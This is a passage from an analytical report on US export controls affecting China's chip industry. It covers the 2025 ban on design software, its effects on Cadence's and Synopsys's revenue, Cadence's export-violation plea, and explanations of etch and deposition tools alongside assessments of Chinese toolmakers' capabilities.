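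Cadence's accounts show the effect most clearly because the company publishes China's share of its revenue every quarter. The last column below is that share multiplied by total revenue. Cadence rounds the shares to whole percentages, so each result could be off by up to $7 million.

| Quarter | Cadence's total revenue | China's share | Revenue from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | $1,061 million | 12% | $127 million |
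| July–September 2024 | $1,215 million | 13% | $158 million |
| January–March 2025 | $1,242 million | 11% | $137 million |
| April–June 2025 | $1,275 million | 9% | $115 million |
| July–September 2025 | $1,339 million | 18% | $241 million |

Cadence's revenue from China fell by about $22 million in the quarter of the ban and then more than doubled. Over the two quarters, it was about 25% higher than a year before. Some of the rebound was delayed revenue. In Cadence's *CDNS Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), John Wall, the chief financial officer, said the company had paused revenue from affected customers and taken their orders out of its backlog because the restrictions still applied when the quarter closed on 30 June. But at the first quarter's rate, 38 days of Chinese revenue would be less than $60 million, while the increase Cadence (2025) reported for the third quarter was about $126 million.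 The rest must have come from other business, possibly including customers who bought early for fear of another ban.

Despite the curbs, Cadence raised its 2025 revenue forecast by $50 million because of demand across all regions (Cadence, *Exceeded Q2 Guidance for Revenue & Non-GAAP EPS*, 2025). John Wall, its chief financial officer, had expected sales in China to be flat that year and now expected a slight rise.

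Synopsys had more to lose, with nearly $1 billion of revenue from China in fiscal 2024, about 16% of its total. In September it cut its forecast of annual earnings per share from $15.11–15.19 to $12.76–12.80, and its shares fell by more than 18% in after-hours trading. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Shares of Synopsys crater after export restrictions derail China sales* (2025) attributes the fall to the export restrictions, but on the company's earnings call Ghazi also cited trouble at a large foundry customer and Synopsys product decisions that had not worked out. The purchase of Ansys also added interest payments and new shares, both of which reduce earnings per share.

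The damage was mostly in licensed circuit blocks, where quarterly revenue fell by 8% to $428 million. Revenue from design automation, which includes the software the letters covered, rose by 23% worldwide. Synopsys told analysts that sales in China improved on the previous quarter, although the ban covered more than a third of the period. Sales there had been weak before the letters came, so the ban can't explain all of their 22% fall for the full fiscal year.

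Investors expected Chinese suppliers to gain. On 29 May shares in Primarius and Semitronix, which makes software for improving chip yields, rose by 20%, the daily limit on their exchanges. Empyrean's shares rose by 14.7%. Liao (2025), in *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*, reports that Empyrean and Semitronix lost some of these gains the next day, while Primarius rose another 4.3%. There seem to be no public figures for the orders these firms won during the ban. Even a customer that began testing a Chinese tool in June might not have paid for it until much later.

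### Cadence's guilty plea

Less than four weeks after the ban ended, Cadence admitted to violating an older, narrower export control. The National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university in Changsha, had been on the Entity List since February 2015. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold or lent design software, hardware and circuit designs 56 times between 2015 and 2020 to Central South CAD Center, an alias of the university.

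The alias was fairly easy to see through. The center had been a customer since at least 2002, and according to the Department of Justice, Cadence's database listed the center's address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, while the campus had an address at 54 Deya Road. Cadence stopped selling to the center in September 2020 but then agreed to assign its contracts to Phytium, a chip designer linked to the same university. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted this as two more violations.

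Cadence pleaded guilty to conspiracy to violate export controls and agreed to pay about $141 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *US Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement*. Wall put the sales in question at about $45 million, so the penalty was roughly three times the revenue.

A control on named customers depends on the vendor knowing, and wanting to know, who its customers are. Here it failed for five years at one of only three companies that BIS had to watch. A control on a whole country is easier to enforce, since a Chinese address is enough to require a licence, but it restricts every civilian chip designer there.

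### Strong leverage or a lesson in leaving

The dispute over rare earths resumed on 9 October, when China extended its export controls. The next day Trump announced an additional 100% tariff and export controls on "any and all critical software", both to take effect on 1 November. He did not define critical software, though design software would have been an obvious candidate. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the new controls and the United States dropped both threats. Washington also suspended a recent rule that extended the Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

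One can read this as proof that the leverage is strong. China wanted the software back and approved exports that the United States badly needed. Trivium China thought a lasting ban would be disproportionately disruptive and saw this one as a negotiating tactic.

The positions before and after the deal suggest that the software ban gave Washington real leverage, but only about as much as China had. At the start of 2025 most Chinese companies could buy American design software freely, and American companies could buy Chinese rare earths without the new licences. By July the software was freely available again but the rare earths still needed licences, so the ban had undone only part of the damage from China's controls. It also did not deter China from tightening those controls three months later, even though China knew the United States could withhold software again.

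The ban gave Chinese buyers another reason to leave American design software, but Huawei and its Chinese partners had been building their own tools since at least 2023, so at most it sped up work that was already under way. The vendors' revenue does not show a broad move away from American software either. Cadence expects China's share of its revenue in 2026 to be about the same as in 2024. If Chinese customers were abandoning American software in general, Cadence's sales in China should have fallen along with those of Synopsys.

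Revenue is a poor guide to customers' intentions, however, because switching takes at least two to three years. A customer that decided to leave in July 2025 would probably still be paying for its old tools today, and might even have bought more to last until the Chinese replacements were ready. Better evidence would be the tools that Chinese companies choose for new projects, or the length of the licences they renew, but vendors publish neither by country.

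Forty days was also too short to show what a lasting ban would do. If licences run for three years and expire evenly over time, fewer than 4% of them would have run out during the ban. Few teams would have needed an update for a new manufacturing process in those weeks, and anyone who expected a trade deal could wait. The episode showed that Washington can cut off new sales, downloads and support within days, and restore them just as fast. How Chinese chip design would fare after two years without renewals can still only be inferred from how the software works.

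### The rules in force now

Withdrawing the letters restored the earlier rules. Vendors still need a licence to send China software for gate-all-around chips, or to supply military users and companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei. A BIS rule of December 2024 also requires a licence when the vendor knows that the customer will use the software to design an advanced chip for manufacture in China. For logic chips, "advanced" means roughly 16 nm and below. The same rule clarified that export controls apply to software licence keys, including those that renew a customer's access. Outside these cases, vendors can send ordinary design software to China without a licence.

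The newest chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provisions concern data centres and the chips themselves, and its summary lists no new control on design software. It could still make the software less useful to some Chinese designers, who may find no foreign foundry willing to make their chips even if they have every software licence they need. When a foundry makes an advanced logic chip for a designer that the US government has not approved or authorised, it must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre processor. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered.

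BIS could also send new letters at any time. In August 2026, Synopsys (2026) was still telling investors that its financial targets assumed no further changes to export controls or the Entity List.

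## Etch tools: cutting patterns into the wafer

Even with all the software licences it needs, a chip designer depends on a factory that can cut the design into silicon. Etch tools account for about 22% of spending on wafer-processing equipment and deposition tools about 23%, according to Gartner figures in AMEC's 2025 annual report (中微公司, *2025 年年度报告*). Shanghai-based AMEC and Beijing-based Naura are China's two main makers of etch tools.

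### Inside the chamber

The simplest way to etch is with liquid chemicals, but a liquid etches sideways as well as down, so it undercuts the resist and widens the pattern. That is acceptable for large features but not for a line 20 nm wide, so advanced fabs do most of their etching with plasma.

The tool holds the wafer in a vacuum chamber and lets in a thin gas. For silicon dioxide, a common insulator, the gas is usually a compound of carbon and fluorine. Radio-frequency power creates an electric field that reverses direction millions of times a second. Free electrons in the gas follow the field and crash into the gas molecules. Some collisions knock off an electron and leave a positively charged ion. Others break the molecule into radicals, uncharged fragments that react very readily.

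Radicals cause most of the chemical reactions. Fluorine radicals combine with silicon to form silicon tetrafluoride, a gas that a pump removes. But radicals drift in all directions, so on their own they would undercut the mask much as a liquid etchant does.

Ions make the etch cut downward. Electrons are so light that they reach the wafer before the ions and leave it negatively charged. The charge pulls the positive ions down through the last few millimetres or less, and because the gas is so thin, most of them hit nothing on the way. They strike the bottom of a hole almost vertically, and few hit the side walls. At the bottom they break chemical bonds, which can make the reaction run ten times as fast. Carbon from the gas also coats the walls with a protective film, while the ions keep clearing it from the bottom.

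A good etch also has to be selective. Selectivity is the rate at which the tool removes the target material divided by the rate at which it removes the mask. At a selectivity of 10 to 1, cutting a hole 10 micrometres deep uses up 1 micrometre of mask, so the mask must be at least that thick.

Etching also has to be uniform. A hole at the edge of a 300 mm wafer must match one at the centre, and one cut a week later in a neighbouring chamber. Tools therefore control gas flow and temperature separately in different zones of the wafer. AMEC says that one of its machines, which etches two wafers side by side, has matched the two etch rates to within 0.02 nm per minute at best, a difference each minute of about a tenth of the width of a silicon atom.

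### Which chips need which kind of etching

A capacitively coupled plasma (CCP) tool makes plasma between two parallel plates, one of which holds the wafer. It drives high-energy ions into hard materials, so fabs use it mainly on insulators. It cuts the contact holes and wiring trenches in logic chips, the capacitor holes in DRAM and the deep holes in NAND flash.

An inductively coupled plasma (ICP) tool has a coil outside the chamber. Current in the coil drives currents in the gas, creating a dense plasma, while a separate power supply under the wafer controls how hard the ions hit. Gentler, evenly spread ions suit soft or thin materials, such as the silicon of a transistor. ICP tools also cut the deep holes through silicon that connect the stacked chips in HBM. Making any advanced processor or memory chip requires both CCP and ICP tools.

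Atomic layer etching is slow but precise. The tool exposes the surface to a gas such as chlorine, which reacts with the top layer of atoms and stops because it can't reach the atoms below. The tool then pumps out the leftover gas, sends in ions with just enough energy to remove the altered layer, and repeats the cycle. If each cycle removes half a nanometre, a 10 nm cut takes 20 cycles, and its depth depends more on the number of cycles than on their timing. Fabs use the method for the most delicate steps in logic chips at about 7 nm and below, where cutting a nanometre or two too deep can ruin a transistor.

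Gate-all-around transistors require an extra etch step to remove the layers of silicon-germanium between the sheets of silicon that will carry the current. Only radicals, not vertical ions, can get underneath the sheets, so the result depends almost entirely on selectivity.

The deepest etching is in NAND flash, where manufacturers now stack more than 200 layers of memory cells and cut holes down through the stack. A hole's aspect ratio is its depth divided by its width, so a hole 10 micrometres deep and 100 nm wide has an aspect ratio of 100 to 1. Few fresh radicals reach the bottom of such a hole, and waste gas doesn't escape easily. The ions also have to travel almost straight down. An ion that enters at one edge, tilted one degree towards the opposite wall, hits that wall after 5.7 micrometres, little more than halfway down.

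Cryogenic etching cools the wafer to well below 0°C. Reactive molecules stick more readily to a cold surface, so more of them are present where the ions land. The cold also slows unwanted reactions on the side walls. As a result, the hole deepens faster and stays straighter. A proposal in the United States would ban sales of cryogenic etch tools to China.

A chipmaker without such a tool can still build tall memory by making the stack in two parts and etching each separately, so that two holes of 50 to 1 replace one of 100 to 1. This takes many extra steps, and the two halves have to line up, so the chips cost more. NAND flash otherwise depends little on lithography and heavily on etching, according to the broker BOCOM International's *刻蚀设备优势明显，产品进一步多元化，首予买入* (2025). Among advanced chips, it is therefore the type where good etch tools can do the most to offset poor lithography.

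### How etching and deposition replace EUV

Logic chips and DRAM need very fine lines, and lithography limits how fine a fab can print them. The relevant measure is pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The best DUV machines, which use an older form of ultraviolet light, can print a pitch of about 80 nm in one exposure. EUV machines can print less than half of that, but ASML cannot sell them to China. Chinese fabs have to get finer lines by self-aligned multi-patterning, in which the exposure provides only a starting pattern:

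1. The fab deposits a sacrificial layer and prints lines of resist on it at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. It etches these lines into the sacrificial layer and trims them to a width of 20 nm, which leaves gaps of 60 nm. Engineers call the temporary lines mandrels.
3. It deposits a film 20 nm thick that covers the tops, the sides and the floors of the gaps evenly.
4. It etches straight down until the film has gone from the tops and the floors. On the sides the film is much taller than it is thick, so it survives as upright strips, called spacers.
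5. It etches away the mandrels with a chemistry that spares the spacers. Two lines now stand where there was one, each 20 nm wide with gaps of 20 nm, so the pitch is 40 nm.
6. It etches the pattern of the spacers into the layer below.

To reach a pitch of 20 nm, the fab puts a second sacrificial layer under the first. Step 6 then produces a new set of mandrels at a pitch of 40 nm. The fab trims them to a width of 10 nm and repeats steps 3 to 6 with a film 10 nm thick.

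| Method | Final pitch | Exposures | Deposition steps | Etch steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 80 nm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Double patterning | 40 nm | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Quadruple patterning | 20 nm | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Each doubling therefore adds at least two deposition steps and three etch steps. Real processes also use extra masking layers, and because the spacers form closed loops around the mandrels, the fab needs at least one more exposure and etch to cut them into separate lines. An EUV machine can print a 40 nm pitch directly, so for a chip with ten layers at that pitch, a fab without EUV would need at least 20 more deposition steps and 30 more etch steps.

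The quality of the tools also matters more. If the film in step 3 is 21 nm thick instead of 20, the gap between neighbouring mandrels shrinks to 60 − 2 × 21 = 18 nm, while the gaps that the mandrels leave behind are still 20 nm. A 1 nm error in deposition becomes a 2 nm error in the pattern, and a second doubling builds on it. The etch and deposition tools set much of the line spacing in multi-patterning, whereas the lithography machine sets it in a single exposure.

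Keeping EUV machines out of China has therefore made Chinese fabs more dependent on etch and deposition. SMIC needed multi-patterning to make Huawei's 7 nm processor, and it has to buy more of these tools than TSMC would for the same number of wafers, so withholding them would hurt SMIC more. But the extra demand also helps Chinese toolmakers. AMEC tells its shareholders that double and quadruple patterning have given it an opportunity to grow rapidly.

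### What protects Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials

American firms had 59% of the world market for dry etch tools in 2024, Japanese firms 29% and Chinese firms 11%, according to CSET. Most of the American share belongs to Lam Research, which probably has around 45% of the world market, and most of the rest to Applied Materials, which has perhaps 15%. Tokyo Electron's share was 23% in 2025. *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), which contains newer CSET data, puts China's share of the combined market for etch and cleaning tools at 10.2% in 2025.

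Much of what an etch supplier provides to a fab is the recipe, the full list of settings for one step. It specifies the gases and their flow, the pressure, the temperature of each zone, and the power at each frequency, often with different values for each phase of the etch. A recipe for a Lam chamber will not give the same result in an AMEC chamber, because the plasma has a different shape. A fab that changes supplier must redevelop the step and run test wafers through all the later steps before it knows whether yield has suffered.

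Even TSMC, which can buy from anyone, does not switch tool suppliers lightly. It looked into removing Chinese tools from its 3 nm lines, but Taiwan News notes that replacing qualified suppliers is slow. In this case, the difficulty of switching protected the Chinese suppliers.

Incumbents also learn from working with chipmakers on processes that are years from production. Chinese toolmakers used to have few chances to do this, even with Chinese chipmakers. Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026) explain in *China Semicap*, a study by the broker Bernstein, that Chinese fabs once treated local suppliers as backups. Buying foreign tools was the quickest way for fabs to build their own know-how, so helping a local supplier was a favour. After the US introduced controls in October 2022, fabs that did not invest in local suppliers risked having no tools for their next advanced lines. The fabs therefore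 gave local suppliers access to processes they had kept closed and let them test early prototypes on production lines. AMEC says it now develops a new tool in two years or less, down from three to five years.

The third protection is the installed base, the machines already in factories. A supplier earns money from parts and service for these machines, and learns how its designs drift and fail from thousands of chambers running every day. AMEC is building its own base. By the end of June 2026 it had more than 8,800 chambers on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). That total includes its deposition tools and machines for making LEDs. About 6,800 of its etch chambers were in use by the end of 2025, including more than 5,000 CCP and 1,800 ICP chambers.

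### How good AMEC's and Naura's tools are

A "3 nm etch tool" is a machine that performs at least one etch step in a 3 nm process. Such a process has many etch steps, some of them easy, so it is hard to judge a tool by its node without knowing which step it performs. The table gives the status of AMEC's tools by application. Most of it comes from the annual report and describes the end of 2025. The entry for 90 to 1 comes from *高端刻蚀设备全面导入，先进膜薄运付量快速增长* (胡, 叶 and colleagues, 2026), a Guosen Securities analyst note that largely repeats company statements.

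| Application | Type of tool | Status according to AMEC |
|---|---|---|
| Contact holes and wiring trenches in logic below 7 nm | CCP | Several test machines have passed customers' trials; a newer model capable of atomic layer etching was a laboratory prototype |
| Thin and soft layers in 5 nm logic | ICP | Some steps in volume production |
| Thin and soft layers in DRAM and NAND flash | ICP | Some steps in volume production |
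| Memory holes and trenches up to 60 to 1 | CCP | Holes in volume production since 2024, trenches since 2025 |
| Memory holes up to 90 to 1 | Cryogenic CCP | Shipped to a customer for testing by May 2026 |
| Vertical connections through silicon | ICP | Repeat orders for advanced packaging; successful trials on stacked chips |

AMEC's boldest claim is that factories abroad use its CCP tools at 3 nm and in the next generation. The 3 nm part has decent outside support. TSMC considered removing Chinese tools from its 3 nm lines, which implies that it had some there, and TrendForce, citing Nikkei, names AMEC's etch tools among the Chinese equipment in TSMC's earlier advanced lines.

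The quantities must be small, though. AMEC's revenue from Taiwan was 215 million yuan (about $30 million) in 2025, less than 2% of its total and down almost a third from 2024. At the company's average price, that would pay for about 25 chambers. AMEC's ICP tools also seem to be further behind. AMEC says the goals of its project for 5 nm and 3 nm logic include finishing a first prototype for 3 nm, which suggests that it doesn't yet have such a machine in production.

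TSMC has qualified only Japanese, American and European tools for its 2 nm lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly cuts Chinese chipmaking tools from 2nm fabs*. This is only weak evidence that AMEC's tools aren't good enough, because TSMC had a good reason to drop Chinese tools whatever their quality. US lawmakers were advancing a bill to stop companies that receive American subsidies from buying them.

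TrendForce's *China’s Etching Tool Giant AMEC Flags Up to 35% Profit Growth* (2026) repeats a claim from the Chinese outlet ijiwei that TSMC's Nanjing factory ordered AMEC tools for etching insulators at 5 nm. The claim seems doubtful because Fortune (2025) describes TSMC's main Chinese base as an "older-generation facility". TSMC may have ordered tools that can etch at 5 nm but be using them for easier work.

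Customers in mainland China provided 97% of AMEC's revenue in 2025. Five customers, which the annual report does not name, accounted for 75%. One known customer is the DRAM maker CXMT. When CXMT listed its shares in July 2026, AMEC disclosed that CXMT was using AMEC's CCP tools for several key steps in volume production, according to TrendForce's *AMEC Targets 60% High-End Market Coverage Within Five Years* (2026). AMEC's next tool for deep holes was still being qualified on a production line. CXMT's progress matters for AI because a Chinese supply of HBM would need Chinese DRAM.

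AMEC's position is easiest to measure in deep memory etching. Its tool for etching holes with a depth-to-width ratio of 60 to 1 has more than 300 chambers in stable production, according to 胡 and colleagues. At a width of 100 nm, that ratio allows a hole 6 micrometres deep, and 90 to 1 would allow 9. A tool in customer trials may need a year or more of changes before a fab trusts it with production, so Chinese memory makers without foreign cryogenic tools probably still have to split their tallest stacks.

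胡 and colleagues also report two results further from production. An ICP tool has reached 140 to 1 for a future DRAM with cells in several layers, and AMEC has sent it to a Chinese memory maker for trials. Another tool removes silicon-germanium more than 700 times as fast as silicon, the selectivity that gate-all-around transistors require. That figure comes from laboratory tests, which show little about how a machine performs after months of continuous use.

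Naura's ability at each etch step is harder to assess. Lin and colleagues list its etch tools as ICP, which suggests that it is strongest in etching silicon and other thin or soft layers and relies less on the deep insulator etching that AMEC is known for. They say its customers include leading Chinese makers of logic, DRAM and NAND flash. In CSET's data, Naura and AMEC each had about 5% of the world dry etch market in 2024, or roughly $900 million in sales each. Sales that large can't be mainly trial machines. But CSET warns against using market share to judge specific capabilities, and many of Naura's sales could be for mature nodes.

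Chinese firms have advanced furthest in dry stripping, which uses plasma to remove leftover resist. China and Japan tie for the largest share of this market, at 35% each, and China's share comes mostly from Beijing-owned Mattson. The market is worth only about $300 million a year.

Outside analysts broadly agree on what Chinese tools still lack. Lin and colleagues find that Chinese tools in general still trail the global leaders in yield and uptime (the share of hours in which a machine is fit to work), though the gap is closing very fast for some types. Some of the newer tools perform about as well as foreign ones and cost around 20% less. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* puts Chinese etch and deposition tools at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though they may process fewer wafers per hour. AMEC itself concedes that Chinese equipment is still somewhat behind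 in range, performance and capacity for volume production. I give that admission the most weight, since a company has little reason to invent it.

A fab can still make chips with etch tools that have lower throughput or uptime. If a Chinese tool processed 20% fewer wafers per hour than a foreign one, the fab would need five Chinese tools to match four foreign ones, plus the extra floor space. Poor uniformity is more serious because it lowers yield, and multi-patterning magnifies the problem.

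The larger obstacle is quantity. Yole Group estimates that Chinese fabs spent $44 billion on wafer-fab equipment in 2025. If etch took its usual 22%, they spent roughly $9.7 billion on etch tools. AMEC's etch sales were 9.83 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion), or 14% of that spending, close to the 15% that ijiwei reports. If Naura sold a similar amount, the two firms would have to more than triple their output to meet Chinese fabs' current demand. AMEC plans to be able to produce at least 70 billion yuan of equipment a year within five years, compared with total sales of 12.4 billion in 2025. Until capacity on that scale exists, losing foreign etch tools would probably do more to limit how many advanced chips China can add than which chips it can make.

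## Deposition and coating tools: adding layers to the wafer

Lin and colleagues put Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market in 2025 at 27% of spending on deposition tools and 31% on etch tools. But fabs deposit films in four main ways, and Chinese firms are far better at some than at others.

### Four ways to make a film

In physical vapour deposition (PVD), the tool holds a slab of solid metal, called the target, opposite the wafer in a vacuum chamber containing a thin argon plasma. Argon ions knock atoms off the target, and these settle on the wafer as a dense, pure metal film. Adding nitrogen produces a compound such as titanium nitride. PVD is fast, but because the atoms travel in nearly straight lines, they coat the top of a trench well and its side walls badly. A narrow hole can close at the mouth before enough metal reaches the bottom.

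Chemical vapour deposition (CVD) starts with gases, which react on the wafer and leave a solid behind. Tungsten, for example, comes from tungsten hexafluoride and hydrogen:

WF₆ + 3 H₂ → W + 6 HF

The tungsten stays on the wafer and a pump removes the hydrogen fluoride. Gas can get round corners, so CVD covers side walls better than PVD does. Fabs use CVD for most insulators and some metals. Low-pressure CVD relies on high heat to drive the reaction. Plasma-enhanced CVD breaks up the gases with a plasma instead, so the wafer can stay below about 400°C. More heat would damage the copper wiring once the chip has it.

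Epitaxy is a kind of CVD in which the new atoms continue the crystal pattern of the silicon beneath them. The gases contain silicon, germanium or both. The resulting film is a single crystal, which conducts current much more easily than a disordered film. The surface must be extremely clean, because even a trace of oxide can interrupt the pattern.

Atomic layer deposition (ALD) also uses gases but keeps them apart. To make hafnium oxide, the insulator around the gate of a modern transistor, one cycle goes like this:

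1. Pulse: the tool lets in hafnium chloride. Its molecules attach to oxygen-hydrogen groups on the surface, and the reaction stops when no free groups are left, however much gas is in the chamber.
2. Purge: an inert gas sweeps out the leftover molecules.
3. Pulse: the tool lets in water vapour, which replaces the remaining chlorine with oxygen-hydrogen groups. The surface now has a thin layer of hafnium oxide and can react again.
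4. Purge: the inert gas clears the chamber for the next cycle.

Because the reaction in each pulse stops by itself, the film grows equally thick on tops, walls and undersides, as long as enough gas reaches them. The number of cycles sets the thickness. At 0.1 nm a cycle, a 5 nm film takes 50 cycles. If each cycle lasts 4 seconds, the film takes 200 seconds, so a chamber that holds one wafer can coat at most 18 wafers an hour.

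Deep holes slow the process further, because the gas takes longer to get in and out. If the purge is too short, the two gases meet and react as in ordinary CVD, and the film comes out uneven. According to Mordor Intelligence's market report *Atomic Layer Deposition Equipment*, large memory makers are ordering tools that keep film thickness within 1% in structures 100 times as deep as they are wide. For a 5 nm film, 1% is 0.05 nm, or half of one cycle's growth.

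Fabs can make up for the slowness by processing many wafers at once. Suppose a furnace holds 100 wafers and needs a minute for each cycle because the gas has much more surface to cover. It would still coat all 100 with a 5 nm film in 50 minutes, or 120 wafers an hour.

### Where the films go in an AI chip

To make a gate-all-around transistor, the fab first uses epitaxy to grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, each several nanometres thick. It then uses CVD to add a temporary gate and some of the insulation. Next, it cuts notches into the ends of the silicon-germanium layers, fills them with an insulator by ALD, and uses epitaxy again to grow the source and drain, the regions that current flows between.

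After an etch tool removes the rest of the silicon-germanium, the silicon sheets hang free with narrow gaps between them. ALD coats every sheet on all sides, first with hafnium oxide and then with the metals of the gate. If the gap is 10 nm and the oxide is 2 nm thick on each face, only 6 nm is left for metal. PVD wouldn't work here because its atoms can't reach the undersides of the sheets.

The wiring depends more on PVD. Plasma-enhanced CVD lays down the insulator, and the fab etches trenches in it. PVD then lines the trenches with a barrier, often tantalum and tantalum nitride, which stops copper from leaking into the insulator. PVD also adds a thin layer of copper over the barrier, and a plating bath fills the rest of the trench. The barrier takes up space that could have carried current. In a trench 20 nm wide, a barrier 3 nm thick on each wall leaves 14 nm for copper. Fabs therefore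 want thinner barriers for the finest wires, sometimes made by ALD, or metals other than copper that need less of a barrier or none.

High-bandwidth memory requires ALD inside each DRAM chip and mostly CVD and PVD to connect the chips. A DRAM capacitor is a deep, narrow structure that the fab lines with an electrode, an insulator and a second electrode, using ALD. For the vertical connections between chips, the fab etches much wider holes through the silicon, lines them with an insulator by CVD, adds a barrier and a copper layer by PVD, and fills them with copper in a plating bath. A Chinese supplier could therefore make good tools for stacking memory chips but none suitable for making the memory cells.

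### Several markets under one name

CSET reports market shares for each method in 2024. Its updated figures for 2025 show China with 9.8% of the world deposition market, up 2.4 percentage points. The estimates in the last column assume that China's share of each method grew in the same proportion as its overall share.

| Type of tool | US share, 2024 | China's share, 2024 | China's share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
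| Physical vapour deposition | 86% | just over 10% | about 13% (estimate) |
| Chemical vapour deposition | 78% | 7% | about 9% (estimate) |
| Atomic layer deposition | | under 1% | about 1% at most (estimate) |
| All deposition | 61% | 7% | 9.8% |

Naura's share of Chinese vendors' deposition sales rose only from 64% to 65%, according to Lin and colleagues, so a reasonable first guess is that growth was even. ALD could be an exception, because AMEC, whose deposition business consists of ALD, low-pressure CVD and epitaxy, increased its share of those sales from 1% to 3%.

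The total for all deposition tools also includes tools for making semiconductors other than integrated circuits. China was the largest supplier of these in 2024, but they aren't used to make AI chips. Deposition tools for advanced packaging are more relevant, and China ranked second to the United States in supplying them, having already passed Japan. Naura was the leading Chinese supplier.

Estimates of the domestic share, the part of China's spending that goes to Chinese suppliers, also differ. TrendForce relays a report that it had passed 40% for deposition, while Lin and colleagues put it at 27%. The lower figure fits the world data better. China bought between 35% and 42% of the world's wafer-processing equipment in 2025, and Chinese toolmakers sell nearly everything at home. A domestic share of 27% would give them 9–11% of the world market, close to CSET's 9.8%, whereas 40% would give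 them 14–17%. The higher figure may be based on the number of machines instead of money spent, which would raise the Chinese share because Chinese tools are cheaper.

In 2024, Japan had 15% of the deposition market and the Netherlands 11%. Almost all of the Dutch share belongs to ASM International, which KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* describes as a specialist in atomic-level deposition. ASM is a separate company from ASML, which began in 1984 as a joint venture between ASM and Philips.

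ASM probably leads the ALD market, but by how much is unclear. Global Market Insights, another seller of market reports, gives it just over 19% of a $4.7 billion market in 2025, or about $0.9 billion. That looks too low, because the Dutch 11% share of all deposition is worth about $2.5 billion at the market's 2025 size. ALD would then make up little more than a third of ASM's sales, although the company is known for it. The size of the ALD market is also uncertain, since Mordor Intelligence puts it at $7.2 billion.

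The Japanese company Kokusai Electric makes furnaces that treat wafers in batches. Lin and colleagues say that its batch ALD tools are used most for NAND flash, and expect advanced fabs to adopt them more widely, especially for gate-all-around transistors. Applied Materials agreed to buy Kokusai in 2019 but dropped the deal in 2021 after failing to get approval from China's competition regulator. If the purchase had gone through, the US government would have had more direct control over these furnaces.

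The United States could cut off most of the world's supply of physical and chemical vapor deposition tools on its own. For atomic layer deposition (ALD) tools, it would need other supplier countries to join, because the top suppliers include the Dutch firm ASM and Japan's Tokyo Electron as well as the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research. A US-only ban on ALD tools would mostly move Chinese orders to Dutch and Japanese firms.

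### The machines that coat and develop resist

A machine called the track coats the wafer with photoresist before lithography and develops the resist afterwards. It drops liquid resist onto the middle of the wafer, then spins the wafer at up to a few thousand turns a minute to spread the liquid into an even film. The film's thickness falls with about the square root of the speed, so spinning four times as fast roughly halves it. A hot plate dries the film, and a robot passes the wafer to the lithography machine, which usually stands next to the track.

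After exposure, the track bakes the wafer again to complete the chemical change that the light began. The temperature has to be almost the same across the wafer, because heat also makes the active chemicals spread sideways and blur the lines. The track then develops the resist and rinses the wafer. The Chinese consultancy 汉鼎智库咨询 (2024) points out that any error in the pattern at this point carries over into the etching or ion implantation that follows.

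Tokyo Electron has 91% of this market, making it nearly as dominant in tracks as ASML is in lithography. Komachine's company directory entry, *Tokyo Electron (TEL)*, lists its share of tracks used with EUV as 100%. The EUV share matters little to Chinese fabs while they have no EUV machines, but Tokyo Electron also dominates the DUV tracks they need.

Kingsemi, based in Shenyang, is the main Chinese maker of tracks. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) says Chinese fabs are increasingly adopting its tools, but Lin and colleagues put the domestic share for tracks in the low single digits in 2025. That makes tracks and lithography the two equipment classes where Chinese suppliers have the smallest share of their home market. A forecast cited by 汉鼎智库咨询 put mainland spending on tracks for wafer fabs at $1.8 billion that year, or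 40% of the world total. If the domestic share was 3%, Chinese firms sold only about $54 million of tracks there. Late deliveries reduced Kingsemi's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, so its orders may have been somewhat stronger than its sales.

In October 2024, 汉鼎智库咨询 found that Chinese tracks were behind in precision, stability and throughput. Low throughput is a bigger problem for tracks than for most tools because a slow track holds up the lithography machine beside it. If the lithography machine can expose 300 wafers an hour but the track handles only 240, a fifth of the lithography machine's capacity is wasted. A fab could solve a similar problem in etching by buying more tools, but export controls limit how many advanced lithography machines Chinese fabs can buy. Those fabs therefore have good reason to pair each machine with the best track available, even if a Chinese track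 is much cheaper.

Japan could therefore withhold nearly all advanced tracks without help from any other government. Doing so would probably hurt Tokyo Electron less than it would have two years ago. China's share of the company's sales fell from a peak of 50% in 2024 to 27% in the first quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026). Tokyo Electron also expects its track revenue to grow by more than 50% in the fiscal year ending in March 2027, according to ENVALITH's summary. But Beijing could retaliate against the company's sales of many other tools to China.

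### Naura's and Piotech's tools by film and node

Naura is strongest in PVD, where its share of the world market rose from 1% in 2019 to 10% in 2024. If it sold nearly all of these tools in China, it had roughly a quarter of the Chinese PVD market. It also makes CVD tools and furnaces. According to TrendForce, Naura supplies more than 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines. An oxidation furnace grows oxide from the wafer's own silicon, which is easier than depositing an even film in a deep hole, so Naura's success with furnaces is little evidence of its ability in ALD.

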